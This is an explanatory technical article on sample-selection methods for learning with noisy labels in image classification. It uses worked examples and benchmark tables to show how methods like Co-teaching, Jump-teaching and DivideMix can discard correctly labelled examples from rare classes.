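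In their work on hard clean examples, Pan and colleagues approximate how one training step changes p(c | x), the probability that a model assigns to label c for image x:

change in p(c | x) ∝ ∇ℓ(x, c) · ∇L.

Here ∇ℓ(x, c) is the gradient of the loss that x would have with label c, and ∇L is the gradient of the average loss over the current training batch. The product is large when the two gradients point the same way. A model therefore becomes confident in a label more slowly when fewer examples in the batch support it.

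In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 900 are labelled "domestic ferret" and 100 are labelled "black-footed ferret". The label is correct for 720 of the first group and 80 of the second, and the remaining 200 photographs show other animals. A batch of 100 contains about 72 correct examples of the common label and eight of the rare one. Early in training, a model that has learned only how often each label occurs gives "domestic ferret" a probability of 0.9 and "black-footed ferret" a probability of 0.1 for every photograph. The loss is therefore 0.11 for every photograph labelled "domestic ferret" and 2.30 for every photograph labelled "black-footed ferret".

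Suppose the model next learns to rank correct "domestic ferret" labels ahead of wrong ones, but every example with the rare label still has a higher loss than every example with the common one. Since 20% of the labels are wrong, the small-loss rule keeps the 800 examples with the lowest losses:

| Given label | Correct | Wrong | Correct and selected | Wrong and selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| domestic ferret | 720 | 180 | 720 | 80 |
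| black-footed ferret | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Selection precision and coverage are both high, at 720/800 = 90%, but the selected set contains no black-footed ferrets.

The next model trains on 800 photographs that all have the same label. No example now raises the probability of "black-footed ferret", and every training step lowers it. If it falls to 0.001, the 80 correct examples each have a loss of 6.91, three times what it was before selection. Going back to all the original labels in each round doesn't get them selected, because the model that scores them has never trained on their label.

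### Selection on medical images

Medical datasets are often imbalanced because some diseases are much rarer than others. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents LNMBench, a benchmark that compares ten methods for noisy labels with ordinary training on seven medical datasets. One of the methods is Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other.

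LNMBench gives three accuracy figures for each method, averaged over three runs:

- Best: the highest test accuracy in any epoch. Nobody could pick this epoch in practice without the test labels.
- Last: the average test accuracy over the final epochs, which shows what happens if training simply runs to the end.
- Validation-chosen: the test accuracy in the epoch with the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set. This is closest to what a user could do.

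On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes of similar size, selection worked well. To create instance-dependent noise, the team trained a network on clean labels and replaced some true labels with other labels that this network considered likely. With 50% of the labels wrong, the percentages were:

| Method | Best | Validation-chosen | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.63 | 76.34 | 56.54 |
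| Co-teaching | 91.93 | 89.63 | 86.54 |
| SCE | 90.36 | 90.35 | 56.23 |

Co-teaching led ordinary training by 30 points at the end of training, but by 13 points at the epoch chosen by validation. Much of the 30-point gap arises because ordinary training later memorises the wrong labels. SCE, which changes the loss function and drops no examples, did as well as Co-teaching when training stopped at the right time. Co-teaching also had the advantage of being given the noise rate, and it kept nearly all the correct examples.

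DermaMNIST has 7,008 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, one of them much larger than the rest. With 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching kept almost every correct example of the largest class. In two small classes, it discarded every correct example early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. The correct examples in these classes had higher losses than most of the mislabeled examples in the dataset.

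Overall accuracy hardly reveals this. Co-teaching's validation-chosen score was 73.99%, compared with 80.55% for ordinary training. With 50% noise, the two scores were almost equal (66.23% and 66.53%), and Co-teaching's final score was ten points higher. Even then, Co-teaching did worse in most classes other than the largest.

DISC, which sets a separate confidence threshold for each example, also left out every correct example of one small class. In most other small classes, it selected examples with fairly clean labels, but fewer correct examples as training went on. DISC relabels some of the examples it rejects, and in the largest class this left nearly all the images with correct training labels.

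DermaMNIST differs from PathMNIST in more than class sizes, so the team also made an unbalanced version of PathMNIST. If the largest class has N₀ images, class j keeps

Nⱼ = N₀ · 100^(−j/8), for j = 0, 1, …, 8,

so each class is about 56% as large as the one before it and the last is a hundredth of the first. At 20% noise on the balanced version, Co-teaching and DISC had beaten ordinary training in every class. On the unbalanced version they still had higher overall accuracy, but they did worse on the small classes. This is the most direct evidence in the study that unequal class sizes cause the problem, although the unbalanced version also has fewer images in total. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Learning on Imbalanced Noisy Data via Debiased Sample Selection and LLM-Driven Annotation*, also report biased selection when class sizes are skewed, in methods that ask human experts about the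 doubtful examples.

### Real medical labels

The other three datasets contain real labelling errors. DRTiD has photographs of the retina, graded by community health workers for diabetic eye disease, and Kaggle DR+ covers the same disease. CheXpert has chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from written reports. The table gives the validation-chosen score first and the last score second:

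| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.36 / 46.36 | 67.17 / 65.59 | 34.31 / 37.08 |
| SCE | 55.07 / 56.01 | 65.50 / 65.86 | 38.24 / 40.46 |
| Co-teaching | 36.86 / 38.25 | 62.80 / 62.35 | 35.76 / 35.33 |
| DISC | 44.27 / 45.22 | 53.88 / 54.00 | 33.57 / 31.39 |
| DivideMix | 52.73 / 41.09 | 67.39 / 54.00 | 33.58 / 21.17 |

LNMBench includes six methods that select examples. In 18 comparisons on these datasets, the selection method scored lower than ordinary training 17 times at the end of training, and 15 times when validation data was used to choose the checkpoint. On DRTiD, Co-teaching roughly matched ordinary training on the first three of five classes but failed completely on the last two. If the classes are numbered by severity, as the dataset description suggests, these are the two most serious stages of the disease. On both retinal datasets,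 DISC made almost no correct predictions outside the first class.

These failures look like those on DermaMNIST, but they could have other causes. On DRTiD and CheXpert, the training and test labels came from different sources, so a method could reproduce the health workers' grading faithfully and still score badly against the experts'. DRTiD has only 1,600 training images, so discarding any of them is a significant loss. Each method used the training settings from its original paper, which were usually chosen for everyday photographs. Co-teaching also needs a noise rate, and the study doesn't give one for the real datasets. It also doesn't measure which correct examples each method dropped from those datasets, although it did for DermaMNIST.

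### What rare examples are worth

Feldman's theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why a model often needs the rare examples it discards. Many datasets have a "long tail" of unusual cases. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of image, each making up one in 100,000 images. A training set of 100,000 images contains on average one of each kind, and together these kinds account for 1% of all future images. A model that ignores every example that is the only one of its kind will misclassify most of that 1%.

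Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory. They defined how strongly a model memorises example i, with label yᵢ, as

mem(i) = P(predicts yᵢ if trained with i) − P(predicts yᵢ if trained without i).

A value near 1 means the model can learn almost nothing about this label from the rest of the data. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times for every example. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and compared the models trained with each example to those trained without it.

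About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The memorised examples included outliers and wrong labels, which probably help little, so the correct but unusual ones may help more than this difference indicates.

They also found that 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, each had at least one training image of the same class that clearly helped the model with them. Of these, 1,298 had only one. In most cases the training and test images looked alike. If a selection loop drops that one training image, the model loses its main help with the test image.

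The selection loop is likely to drop these images. The version by Chen and colleagues, for example, checks each label against the prediction of a network that has not trained on that example. When mem(i) is near 1, the network nearly always predicts a different label, so the example fails the check even if its label is correct.

Later work supports the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) describes 100 models, each trained on a random 80% of 40,000 examples. Including a rare example lowered the loss on that example by 2.41 on average and by up to 80.38. The paper concludes that a single rare example strongly affects accuracy on unfamiliar data, though this measurement covers only the example itself. According to the review *SoK* (2023), models probably memorise all examples from the tail, and the examples' memorisation values don't separate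 the useful ones from the mislabelled ones. A useful example, unlike a mislabelled one, helps with at least one other image. Measuring that takes clean test data and a lot of computing, so the remedies for selection loops use signals that are easier to obtain.

### Quotas and thresholds for each class

The simplest remedy is to select separately within each given label, as Gui and colleagues do. If the loop keeps the 80% of photographs with the lowest losses under each label, it keeps 720 labelled "domestic ferret" and 80 labelled "black-footed ferret". If correctly labelled photographs have lower losses than mislabelled ones within both groups, every selected label is correct.

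This quota assumes that both labels have the same error rate, or that the user knows the rate for each. The rarer label can easily be the noisier one. In a larger collection with 9,000 domestic ferrets, mislabelling 1% of them as "black-footed ferret" would add 90 wrong labels to the 80 correct ones. The 80% quota would then keep 136 of these 170 examples, and at least 56 of those would be wrong.

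A threshold for each class, as in SENT, is more flexible, because the number of selected examples can vary. LNMBench also introduces a remedy called MedSSL, which uses the number of examples nₖ with each given label. It first puts the class sizes on a scale from 0 to 1,

αₖ = (log nₖ − log n_min) / (log n_max − log n_min),

and then sets the confidence threshold to

λₖ = λ_tail + (λ_head − λ_tail) · αₖ.

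With labels on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and bounds of 0.5 and 0.9, the thresholds are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. (The paper prints the formula with the two bounds exchanged. That would give the rarest class the strictest threshold, contrary to the paper's own description.)

Adding MedSSL to DISC raised DISC's final score from 45.22% to 57.18% on DRTiD, from 54.00% to 68.47% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.39% to 40.71% on CheXpert. All three results are better than those of ordinary training. But MedSSL also changes the early training and the loss function, and the paper doesn't measure the effect of each change separately. MedSSL doesn't need to know the noise rate, but it takes the class sizes from the noisy labels and lowers the selection threshold for rare classes regardless of how many of their labels are wrong.

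*Geometric Manifold Rectification for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) goes further in protecting a rare class. It drops a common-class example if the most similar examples suggest the other class or give its own class less than 30% confidence. It drops a rare-class example only if the most similar examples suggest the common class with more than 70% confidence, and it never removes more than 10% of the rare class. If 20 of 100 rare-class examples are mislabelled, this limit leaves at least 10 of those 20 in place, and if 90 of 170 are mislabelled, it leaves at least 73.

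*XMix* (2026) gradually makes the selected set more balanced without setting a quota. It starts with a loss-based selection, then searches the nearest neighbours of the selected examples for more correct ones. This can recover the rest of a partly selected class, but would help little when the first selection contains no examples in or near the class, as with the ferrets.

*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) likewise adjusts for class sizes using the counts of given labels, but it limits the loss that one improbable label can cause, so a wrong label on a rare class does less damage even if it stays in the data.

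Class quotas also don't help retain rare kinds of images within a common class. Among the photographs correctly labelled "airplane", the 30 that show airplanes above the sea still have the highest losses.

### A bonus for rarely selected examples

A high loss may mean that a label is wrong, or that the model has had little chance to learn it. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore give rarely selected examples a second chance. They average each example's losses ℓᵢ over the last t epochs, after a transformation that reduces the effect of extreme values, and subtract a bonus:

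score = (1/t) Σ log(1 + ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ²/2) − σ²(t + σ² log(2t)/t²) / (n − σ²).

Here n is the number of times the model selected the example during those epochs, and σ² controls the size of the bonus. The loop keeps the examples with the lowest scores. With t = 5 and σ² = 0.1, the bonus is 0.10 for an example selected every time and 0.56 for one selected once. Compare two examples whose losses are steady:

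| Loss | Times selected | Average after transformation | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The second example now ranks ahead of the first, despite its higher loss. If training on it then lowers its loss, it can stay in the selected set without the bonus. (The formula needs n to be at least 1. For an example never selected, the denominator becomes negative and the bonus turns into a penalty. A second version, with a different average and bonus, doesn't have this problem.)

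To test this on rare classes, Xia and colleagues removed 99% of MNIST's training images of the digits 0 to 4, so that these digits made up about 1% of the training set. They then added label errors between particular classes. With 10% noise, the rare digits' labels made up 0.60% of the examples selected with the bonus and at most 0.13% of those selected by the other methods. Test accuracy with the bonus was nearly 30 points higher than with the other methods. The lead was about five points on Fashion-MNIST, with five classes reduced in the same way, and mostly much smaller on balanced data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, for example, accuracy was 73.67% with the bonus and 73.29% with Co-teaching.

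The method doesn't need class sizes, but the user has to supply the noise rate, which determines how many examples to keep. Xia and colleagues chose σ² with a noisy validation set. They also warn that mislabeled examples are rarely selected too, so they receive the same bonus. They start with a small σ² to limit the damage. With σ² = 0.01, the bonus for an example selected once in five epochs is only 0.05.

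Giving left-out examples a second chance helps most when learning some correct examples makes others easier to learn. After a few black-footed ferrets enter the selected set, the model should find the other ferrets easier to learn, but there should be less improvement on a stoat mislabelled as a black-footed ferret. If only one correct example exists, the model has to memorise it just as it would a wrong label, so a falling loss can't be used to distinguish them.

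### Tracking whether confidence is rising

Pan and colleagues look at how the model's confidence in each label changes during training. On CIFAR-10 with the noisiest human labels, some correctly labelled images of dogs had average losses above 1.2 during the first 30 epochs, in the same range as images of cats wrongly labelled "dog". But for the dogs, the model's confidence in "dog" rose faster than its confidence in any other label, while for the cats, its confidence in "cat" rose slightly faster than its confidence in "dog".

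Their method, confidence tracking, records the gap between the given label y and every other label c after each epoch t:

d_c(t) = p_y(t) − p_c(t).

The label passes if all these gaps tend to grow. To decide whether a series of n values is growing, the method uses the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every value with every earlier one. S is the number of increases minus the number of decreases, and for a positive S the test computes

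Z = (S − 1) / √(n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18).

A large Z means that a series without a trend would be unlikely to rise so consistently. Pan and colleagues require every gap to have a Z above 2.33, which corresponds to a 1% significance level.

For example, suppose a photograph labelled "black-footed ferret" has these probabilities, with the model splitting the remainder evenly among other labels:

| Epoch | black-footed ferret | domestic ferret | Gap |
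|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.69 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.66 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.62 | −0.53 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.48 |

All 15 comparisons show an increase, so S = 15 and Z = 2.63. The gaps to the other labels also grow, and the photograph passes even though its loss is still 2.12 and the model predicts "domestic ferret".

Confidence tracking adds examples to those chosen by another selection method without removing any. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise, it raised the coverage of a loss-based mixture method from 69.3% to 82.4%. Pan and colleagues report that selection precision stayed about the same. Accuracy with human labels rose from 60.2% to 62.7%. The added images were more varied, including rockets at different stages of launch and clocks of different designs. The improvement over DIST, a stronger selection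 method, was smaller, and with half the labels wrong at random, accuracy hardly changed (65.5% instead of 65.6%).

The method does not need class sizes or a noise rate, but it assumes that an image is more likely to have its true label than any other particular label. This is false for the airplanes above the sea, 70% of which were labeled "ship". Confidence in "ship" would rise fastest for the whole group, so tracking would admit the wrong labels and reject the correct ones. A rare class may also be so small that its gradients barely affect the batch, leaving no clear trend. The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose true classes are equally large, so they provide little evidence of how the method would handle a class with a hundredth of the usual number of examples.

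### Debiased Sample Selection

In *Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Pan, Wei and Xie (2026) divide confirmation bias into two problems. A model selects too many examples from classes it learns easily, and it memorises wrong labels that happen to have a low loss. They start with a simple loop that keeps a label if it matches the model's top prediction, then add a separate module for each problem.

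The first module, Marginal Distribution Adjustment, corrects for labels that the model predicts too often. It keeps a running average p′(y) of the probability the model gives to each label. After every batch, the new average is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the batch's average. The module then divides each prediction by this figure and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p̂(y | x) = [p(y | x)/p′(y)] / Σ_c [p(c | x)/p′(c)].

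Suppose the averages are 0.9 for "domestic ferret" and 0.1 for "black-footed ferret", and a photograph labelled "black-footed ferret" has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing these by the averages gives 0.78 and 3.0, which become 0.21 and 0.79 when rescaled to sum to 1. The given label is now the top prediction, so the photograph enters the selected set.

The correction assumes that all classes should be equally common, so it can overcorrect when they aren't. In this example, the corrected prediction is "black-footed ferret" whenever that label's original probability is above 0.1. The loop therefore keeps a stoat mislabelled as a black-footed ferret if the model originally gave that label a probability of 0.15, and drops a correctly labelled domestic ferret if the model was only 85% sure of it.

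The module can instead aim for other class sizes π(y), replacing 1/p′(y) with π(y)/p′(y). If black-footed ferrets make up 10% of the data and the model's average probability for them is also 10%, the module leaves their probabilities unchanged before rescaling. If the loop has pushed that average down to 2%, the module multiplies their probabilities by five before rescaling. This requires the true class sizes, which Pan, Wei and Xie estimate from a small validation set with clean labels.

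The module worked well on CIFAR-10 with 50% instance-dependent noise. About 48% of the ships were labelled "deer", which was also a more common label in the noisy data. The simple loop selected just over 500 of the roughly 2,450 correctly labelled ships. With the module, it selected more than 2,000, and far fewer images wrongly labelled "deer". According to Papernotes' *Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, a summary of the paper, overall accuracy rose from 78.9% to 88.5%, and to 90.1% with the second module. The true classes were equally large, as the correction assumes, so ships were rare only among the given labels.

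The supplement to *Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* describes a test where this assumption is false. The largest true class had ten times as many images as the smallest, and the errors came from human labellers:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.13 | 42.93 |
| Simple loop | 76.36 | 47.80 |
| + first module, equal class sizes | 77.78 | 48.04 |
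| + both modules, equal class sizes | 79.28 | 49.88 |
| + first module, estimated class sizes | 77.96 | 48.19 |
| + both modules, estimated class sizes | 79.89 | 49.94 |

Assuming equal class sizes did little harm, since knowing the real sizes added at most 0.6 points. But if the test images were spread evenly over the classes, as in the standard CIFAR test sets, the measure itself favours this assumption. The imbalance was also only a tenth as severe as in the unbalanced version of PathMNIST.

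The second module, Candidate Class Selection, deals with wrong labels that have already entered the selected set. It applies the Mann–Kendall test to the model's confidence in each label. If confidence in a label other than the given one is rising steadily, the module treats that label as possibly true and leaves it out of the loss. With given label y, model scores f and a set I of such labels, the loss becomes

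−log [exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_c)], summed over the labels c not in I.

An image of an airplane might be labelled "bird" when the model gives probabilities of 0.6 for "airplane", 0.3 for "bird" and 0.1 for everything else. Ordinary training has a loss of 1.20 and lowers the probability of "airplane". If the module leaves "airplane" out, the probability of "bird" among the remaining labels is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.29. The example no longer lowers the model's confidence in "airplane", but it still teaches the model that the image looks more like a bird than like a cat or a ship.

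A hard but correctly labelled example can trigger the same rule if the model's confidence in a similar but wrong class rises for a while. The module then leaves that class out of the loss until confidence in it stops rising. The model can then learn to tell the two classes apart. Relabelling the image would be riskier because it could replace a correct label.

This module doesn't need to be told the noise rate or class sizes, but it relies on the model's rising confidence to indicate the true label. Late in training, it became slightly worse at identifying true labels when the wrong labels named similar classes, as with dogs labelled "cat", because the model had begun to learn those errors too.

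Pan, Wei and Xie also built both modules into a larger system that uses two networks and trains on unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, the system's accuracy was 57.16%, compared with 22.62% without the first module and 48.03% without the second. On Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, accuracy was 75.13% with both modules, 74.71% without the first and 74.60% without the second.

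## Correcting the selection with other models and trusted examples

A second model, or a few examples whose labels people have checked, can catch errors that a selection loop would otherwise keep. How many it catches depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. If the loop keeps an example only when both accept its label, the share of wrong labels that get through is

P(model accepts) × P(check accepts, given that the model accepts).

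Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels are correct, and the model and the check each accept 90% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones:

| | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Selection precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 540 | 80 | 87% | 90% |
| With a check that makes unrelated mistakes | 486 | 16 | 97% | 81% |
| With a check that makes the same mistakes | 540 | 80 | 87% | 90% |

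The unrelated check removes 64 of the 80 wrong labels but also removes 54 correct ones. The other check is equally accurate on its own but removes no labels.

### Two networks that choose for each other

The best-known remedy comes from *Co-teaching* (2018). It trains two networks at the same time, usually with the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch of training examples, the steps are:

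1. Ranking: each network computes its loss on every given label in the batch.
2. Selection: each network picks the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Exchange: each network trains on the examples that the other one picked.

At first the networks keep the whole batch. The share they keep then falls over the first N epochs until it reaches 1 − ε, where ε is the estimated share of wrong labels. With ε = 40%, N = 10 and an even decline, they keep all 128 examples of a batch at the start, about 102 after five epochs and 77 from the tenth epoch on. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) points out that this only works if the networks are already good enough for a low loss to indicate a correct label. It reports more stable results from training both networks to convergence before starting the exchange.

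The exchange is meant to stop a network from confirming its own accidents. *DivideMix* (2020) describes the problem: once a network trains on a wrong label, its loss on that label falls, so the network keeps selecting it. Consider three photographs and a cut-off of 0.69, with invented losses for the snake:

| Photograph | Given label | Loss, network A | Loss, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | worm | 0.20 | 3.10 |
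| Airplane above the sea | ship | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Airplane above the sea | airplane | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Network A happens to have memorised the snake's wrong label, "worm". If A chose its own training data, it would train on that label again and lower its loss on the snake further. In Co-teaching, A passes the snake to B, but B doesn't pass it back. A therefore stops training on the wrong label, and training on correctly labelled snakes should gradually raise its loss on this one. B does train on the wrong label, so the exchange slows the error but doesn't remove it.

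The airplanes are different because 70% of those above the sea are labeled "ship". Both networks learn this from the data, whatever their starting weights. Each then selects mislabeled airplanes for the other to train on and leaves out the correctly labeled ones, as a single network would.

The idea for co-teaching came from co-training, an older method in which two classifiers use two independent sets of features, such as the words on a web page and the words in links pointing to it. In co-teaching, both networks use the same features, so they differ only by chance.

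The two networks also tend to reject the same rare examples, as they did with LNMBench's skin images. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) compared Co-teaching with ordinary training at different levels of class imbalance. With 60% noise and equally sized classes, Co-teaching was 27.5 points more accurate. Its lead shrank to 6.8 points at an imbalance factor of 10 and to 1.8 points at a factor of 50. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) also reports that selection favours the large classes and that repeated selection worsens the imbalance.

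Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching, trains the two networks only on examples where they disagree, to keep them different. In the experiments described below, it did worse than Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 at every noise setting. When 40% of labels were changed to particular similar classes, it scored 58.2%, compared with 79.2% for Co-teaching and 75.9% for ordinary training. This is probably because the examples on which two fairly good networks disagree include many of the mislabeled ones.

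### An earlier state of the same network

Training two networks also takes about twice as much computation as training one. *Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network, checked against itself at different points in training. The paper measures the overlap between two selected sets as the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, sets that one network chose in different epochs overlapped much less than sets chosen by two networks trained side by side.

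Early Cutting uses a later state of a network to check an earlier one's choices. Jump-teaching works in the other direction, with a table that has one yes-or-no entry for each training example:

1. Judging: the network judges the labels in the current batch, but sets these new verdicts aside.
2. Training: it trains on the examples in the batch that the table already marks as correct. These marks date from the previous epoch.
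3. Updating: the new verdicts replace the old ones in the table, for use in the next epoch.

Ji and colleagues explain the benefit by counting how often one biased selection can build on another. Over 200 epochs of 391 batches each, a network that selects its own examples in every batch has one chain of 78,200 selections. Two networks that choose for each other have two chains of 39,100 each. In Jump-teaching, each example has its own chain, which Ji and colleagues put at 100 selections, half the number of epochs.

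The count treats examples as separate, but the same network evaluates them all. Training on one airplane labelled "ship" also lowers the loss on the next airplane with that label, so a shared error can spread from one chain to another.

An experiment by Ji and colleagues supports the idea that frequent selection does harm. They used ordinary small-loss selection on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise and varied the share of selections that took effect. Accuracy deteriorated badly when all or 80% of them did, and was best at 50%.

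Jump-teaching also has its own rule for judging a label. Each class gets a code of plus and minus signs, and the codes of any two classes differ in half their positions. An additional output of the network predicts each sign separately, which gives one small loss per position. Suppose a snake has the label "worm", the network recognises the snake, and the code has four positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
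|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for snake | + | + | − | − |
| Code for worm | + | − | + | − |
| Probability of the worm sign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The losses for "worm" are uneven, with a variance of 1.21. For the label "snake" all four would be 0.11 and the variance would be zero. The rule accepts a label if the variance is at most 0.001, or if the label is the network's top prediction. Unlike the small-loss rule, it needs no noise rate and no ranking against other examples. (If the network has no idea and gives every sign a probability of 0.5, the variance is also zero, so the formula accepts the label whether or not it is correct.)

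This rule also accepts the wrong label for the airplanes above the sea. If the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.7, "ship" is the top prediction and passes, while the correct label, "airplane", fails both parts of the rule.

With 50% symmetric noise, the two ideas contributed as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-loss rule | 59.94 | 35.25 |
| Small-loss rule, choices from an earlier epoch | 69.26 | 36.15 |
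| New rule | 72.70 | 48.64 |
| New rule, choices from an earlier epoch | 84.93 | 51.11 |

Using earlier choices added 9 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1 to 2.5 on CIFAR-100. The new rule added 13 to 16 points on both, so it accounts for more of the improvement than using earlier choices does.

The next table gives test accuracy for the complete method. The fourth column shows the best of the other eight methods in the comparison, which differs from row to row:

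| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Best other method | Jump-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 84.6 | 89.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 62.4 | 67.3 | 88.4 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 27.3 | 28.1 | 70.8 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to similar classes | 75.9 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% to similar classes | 40.1 | 40.0 | 66.6 | 68.4 |

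Jump-teaching leads by 13 points when 80% of the labels are wrong at random, but by less than one point when CIFAR-10 images are mislabeled as particular classes. This is what one would expect if an earlier state of the network corrects random errors better than systematic ones. On datasets with real labeling errors, Jump-teaching scored 75.6% on WebVision, where the next best method scored 63.8%, but it led by only 71.9% to 71.6% on Clothing1M.

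Some of the scores for competing methods may be too low. Ji and colleagues report 22.3% for Co-teaching+ on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, whereas *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* lists 45.5% for the same method at the end of training and 67.4% at its best epoch.

Jump-teaching processed more than twice as many images per second as Co-teaching (4,070 against 1,810) and used less than half the memory (0.70 GB against 1.53 GB). Its speed and memory use were almost the same as those of ordinary training, which processed 4,160 images per second and used 0.68 GB.

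### Replacing suspect labels

Co-teaching and Jump-teaching do not use the images they reject, but DivideMix tries to. It fits two bell curves to each network's losses to divide the labels into correct and suspect ones, and each network uses the other's division. DivideMix then replaces the suspect labels with the networks' averaged predictions, which serve as pseudo-labels, meaning labels that a model produces and then trains on.

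DivideMix makes this division once per epoch. *SemiNLL* (2020) argues that dividing each batch anew would be better, because a wrong decision otherwise does damage for a whole epoch. Ji and colleagues argue for fewer selections, which give errors fewer chances to build up from one selection to the next. Both effects are plausible, but neither paper measures which is larger.

Jump-teaching's delay can also be added to DivideMix. At 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.7% with two networks and from 73.2% to 79.3% with one. So a single network with the delay did better than the usual two networks without it. With 40% of labels changed to similar classes, the delay made little difference (92.1% and 91.9% with two networks).

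In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Chen and colleagues looked at what goes wrong inside DivideMix. After every epoch they compared each training image's given label, true label and predicted label, which gives four outcomes:

| | Prediction is true | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction matches the given label | correct label confirmed | wrong label repeated |
| Prediction differs from the given label | wrong label corrected | wrong correction |

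On CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise, DivideMix repeated only a small share of the wrong labels, so its filter worked. But wrong corrections made up a large part of the training set throughout. For example, the network changed the label of a cat picture from "truck" to "dog".

Wrong corrections accumulate because the network trains on them and becomes more certain. Methods of this kind also sharpen pseudo-labels, which pushes them towards a single class. If pₖ is the averaged probability of class k, the sharpened value is

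pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where a smaller T sharpens more. Suppose the averaged prediction for the cat is 50% dog, 40% cat and 10% something else, and T is 1/3. If the networks learned each pseudo-label exactly, the values would develop like this:

| | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 50% | 40% |
| After one round | 66% | 34% |
| After two rounds | 88% | 12% |
| After three rounds | 99.8% | 0.2% |

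The networks' slight preference for labeling the cat a dog has become near certainty, although they have learned nothing new about the picture. They will then tend to label similar cats as dogs too.

Chen and colleagues' own method, Robust LR, never discards a given label completely. Like the label mixing of Reed and colleagues, it trains on a weighted average of the given label and the model's prediction, which Robust LR sharpens into a pseudo-label. But the weight of the given label, w, varies by example. It is the probability that the label is correct, estimated from the other network's losses.

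Robust LR also randomly changes the training pictures in two ways, a technique called image augmentation. It computes losses and pseudo-labels from lightly cropped or mirrored pictures, then trains on heavily distorted ones with changed colours and shapes and a square cut out. Wrong corrections became much less common with this augmentation.

At 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix's best accuracy was 76.0% and Robust LR's was 92.8%. Most of this 16.8-point gain probably comes from augmentation, because AugDesc, an earlier method with the same main augmentation technique as Robust LR, scored 89.6%. That leaves about three points for everything else. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix scored 31.5%, AugDesc 36.8% and Robust LR 37.5%, which leaves less than one point.

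Removing one component of Robust LR at a time on CIFAR-10 gave these results. All columns but the last show the best epoch:

| Version | 20% noise | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90%, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.5 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Without strong augmentation | 92.6 | 88.1 | 65.3 | 48.7 | 24.3 |
| Given label or pseudo-label, no mixing | 96.3 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 73.8 | 23.9 |
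| Same w for every example | 94.6 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 31.1 |
| One network | 96.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 82.8 | 79.9 |

Augmentation is the only component whose removal does serious damage at every noise level. At 90% noise, however, the method also collapses by the end of training without label mixing or without a separate w for each example. Without mixing, the fitted curves sometimes classed more than 95% of the examples as correctly labelled, and this bad estimate harmed the training that followed.

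The second network added 0.2 points or less at up to 80% noise, but ten points at 90%. Two networks apparently have little to correct in each other when their training data still support the right answer fairly clearly.

These errors were all spread randomly across the classes. In this experiment, "90% noise" means that 90% of the images received a random label, which was sometimes the true one. About 19% of the labels were therefore correct, and each of the nine wrong labels made up 9% of a class, so the true label was still about twice as common as any other. When images were instead mislabeled as similar classes at a rate of 40%, Robust LR scored only one point higher than DivideMix (94.4% versus 93.4%).

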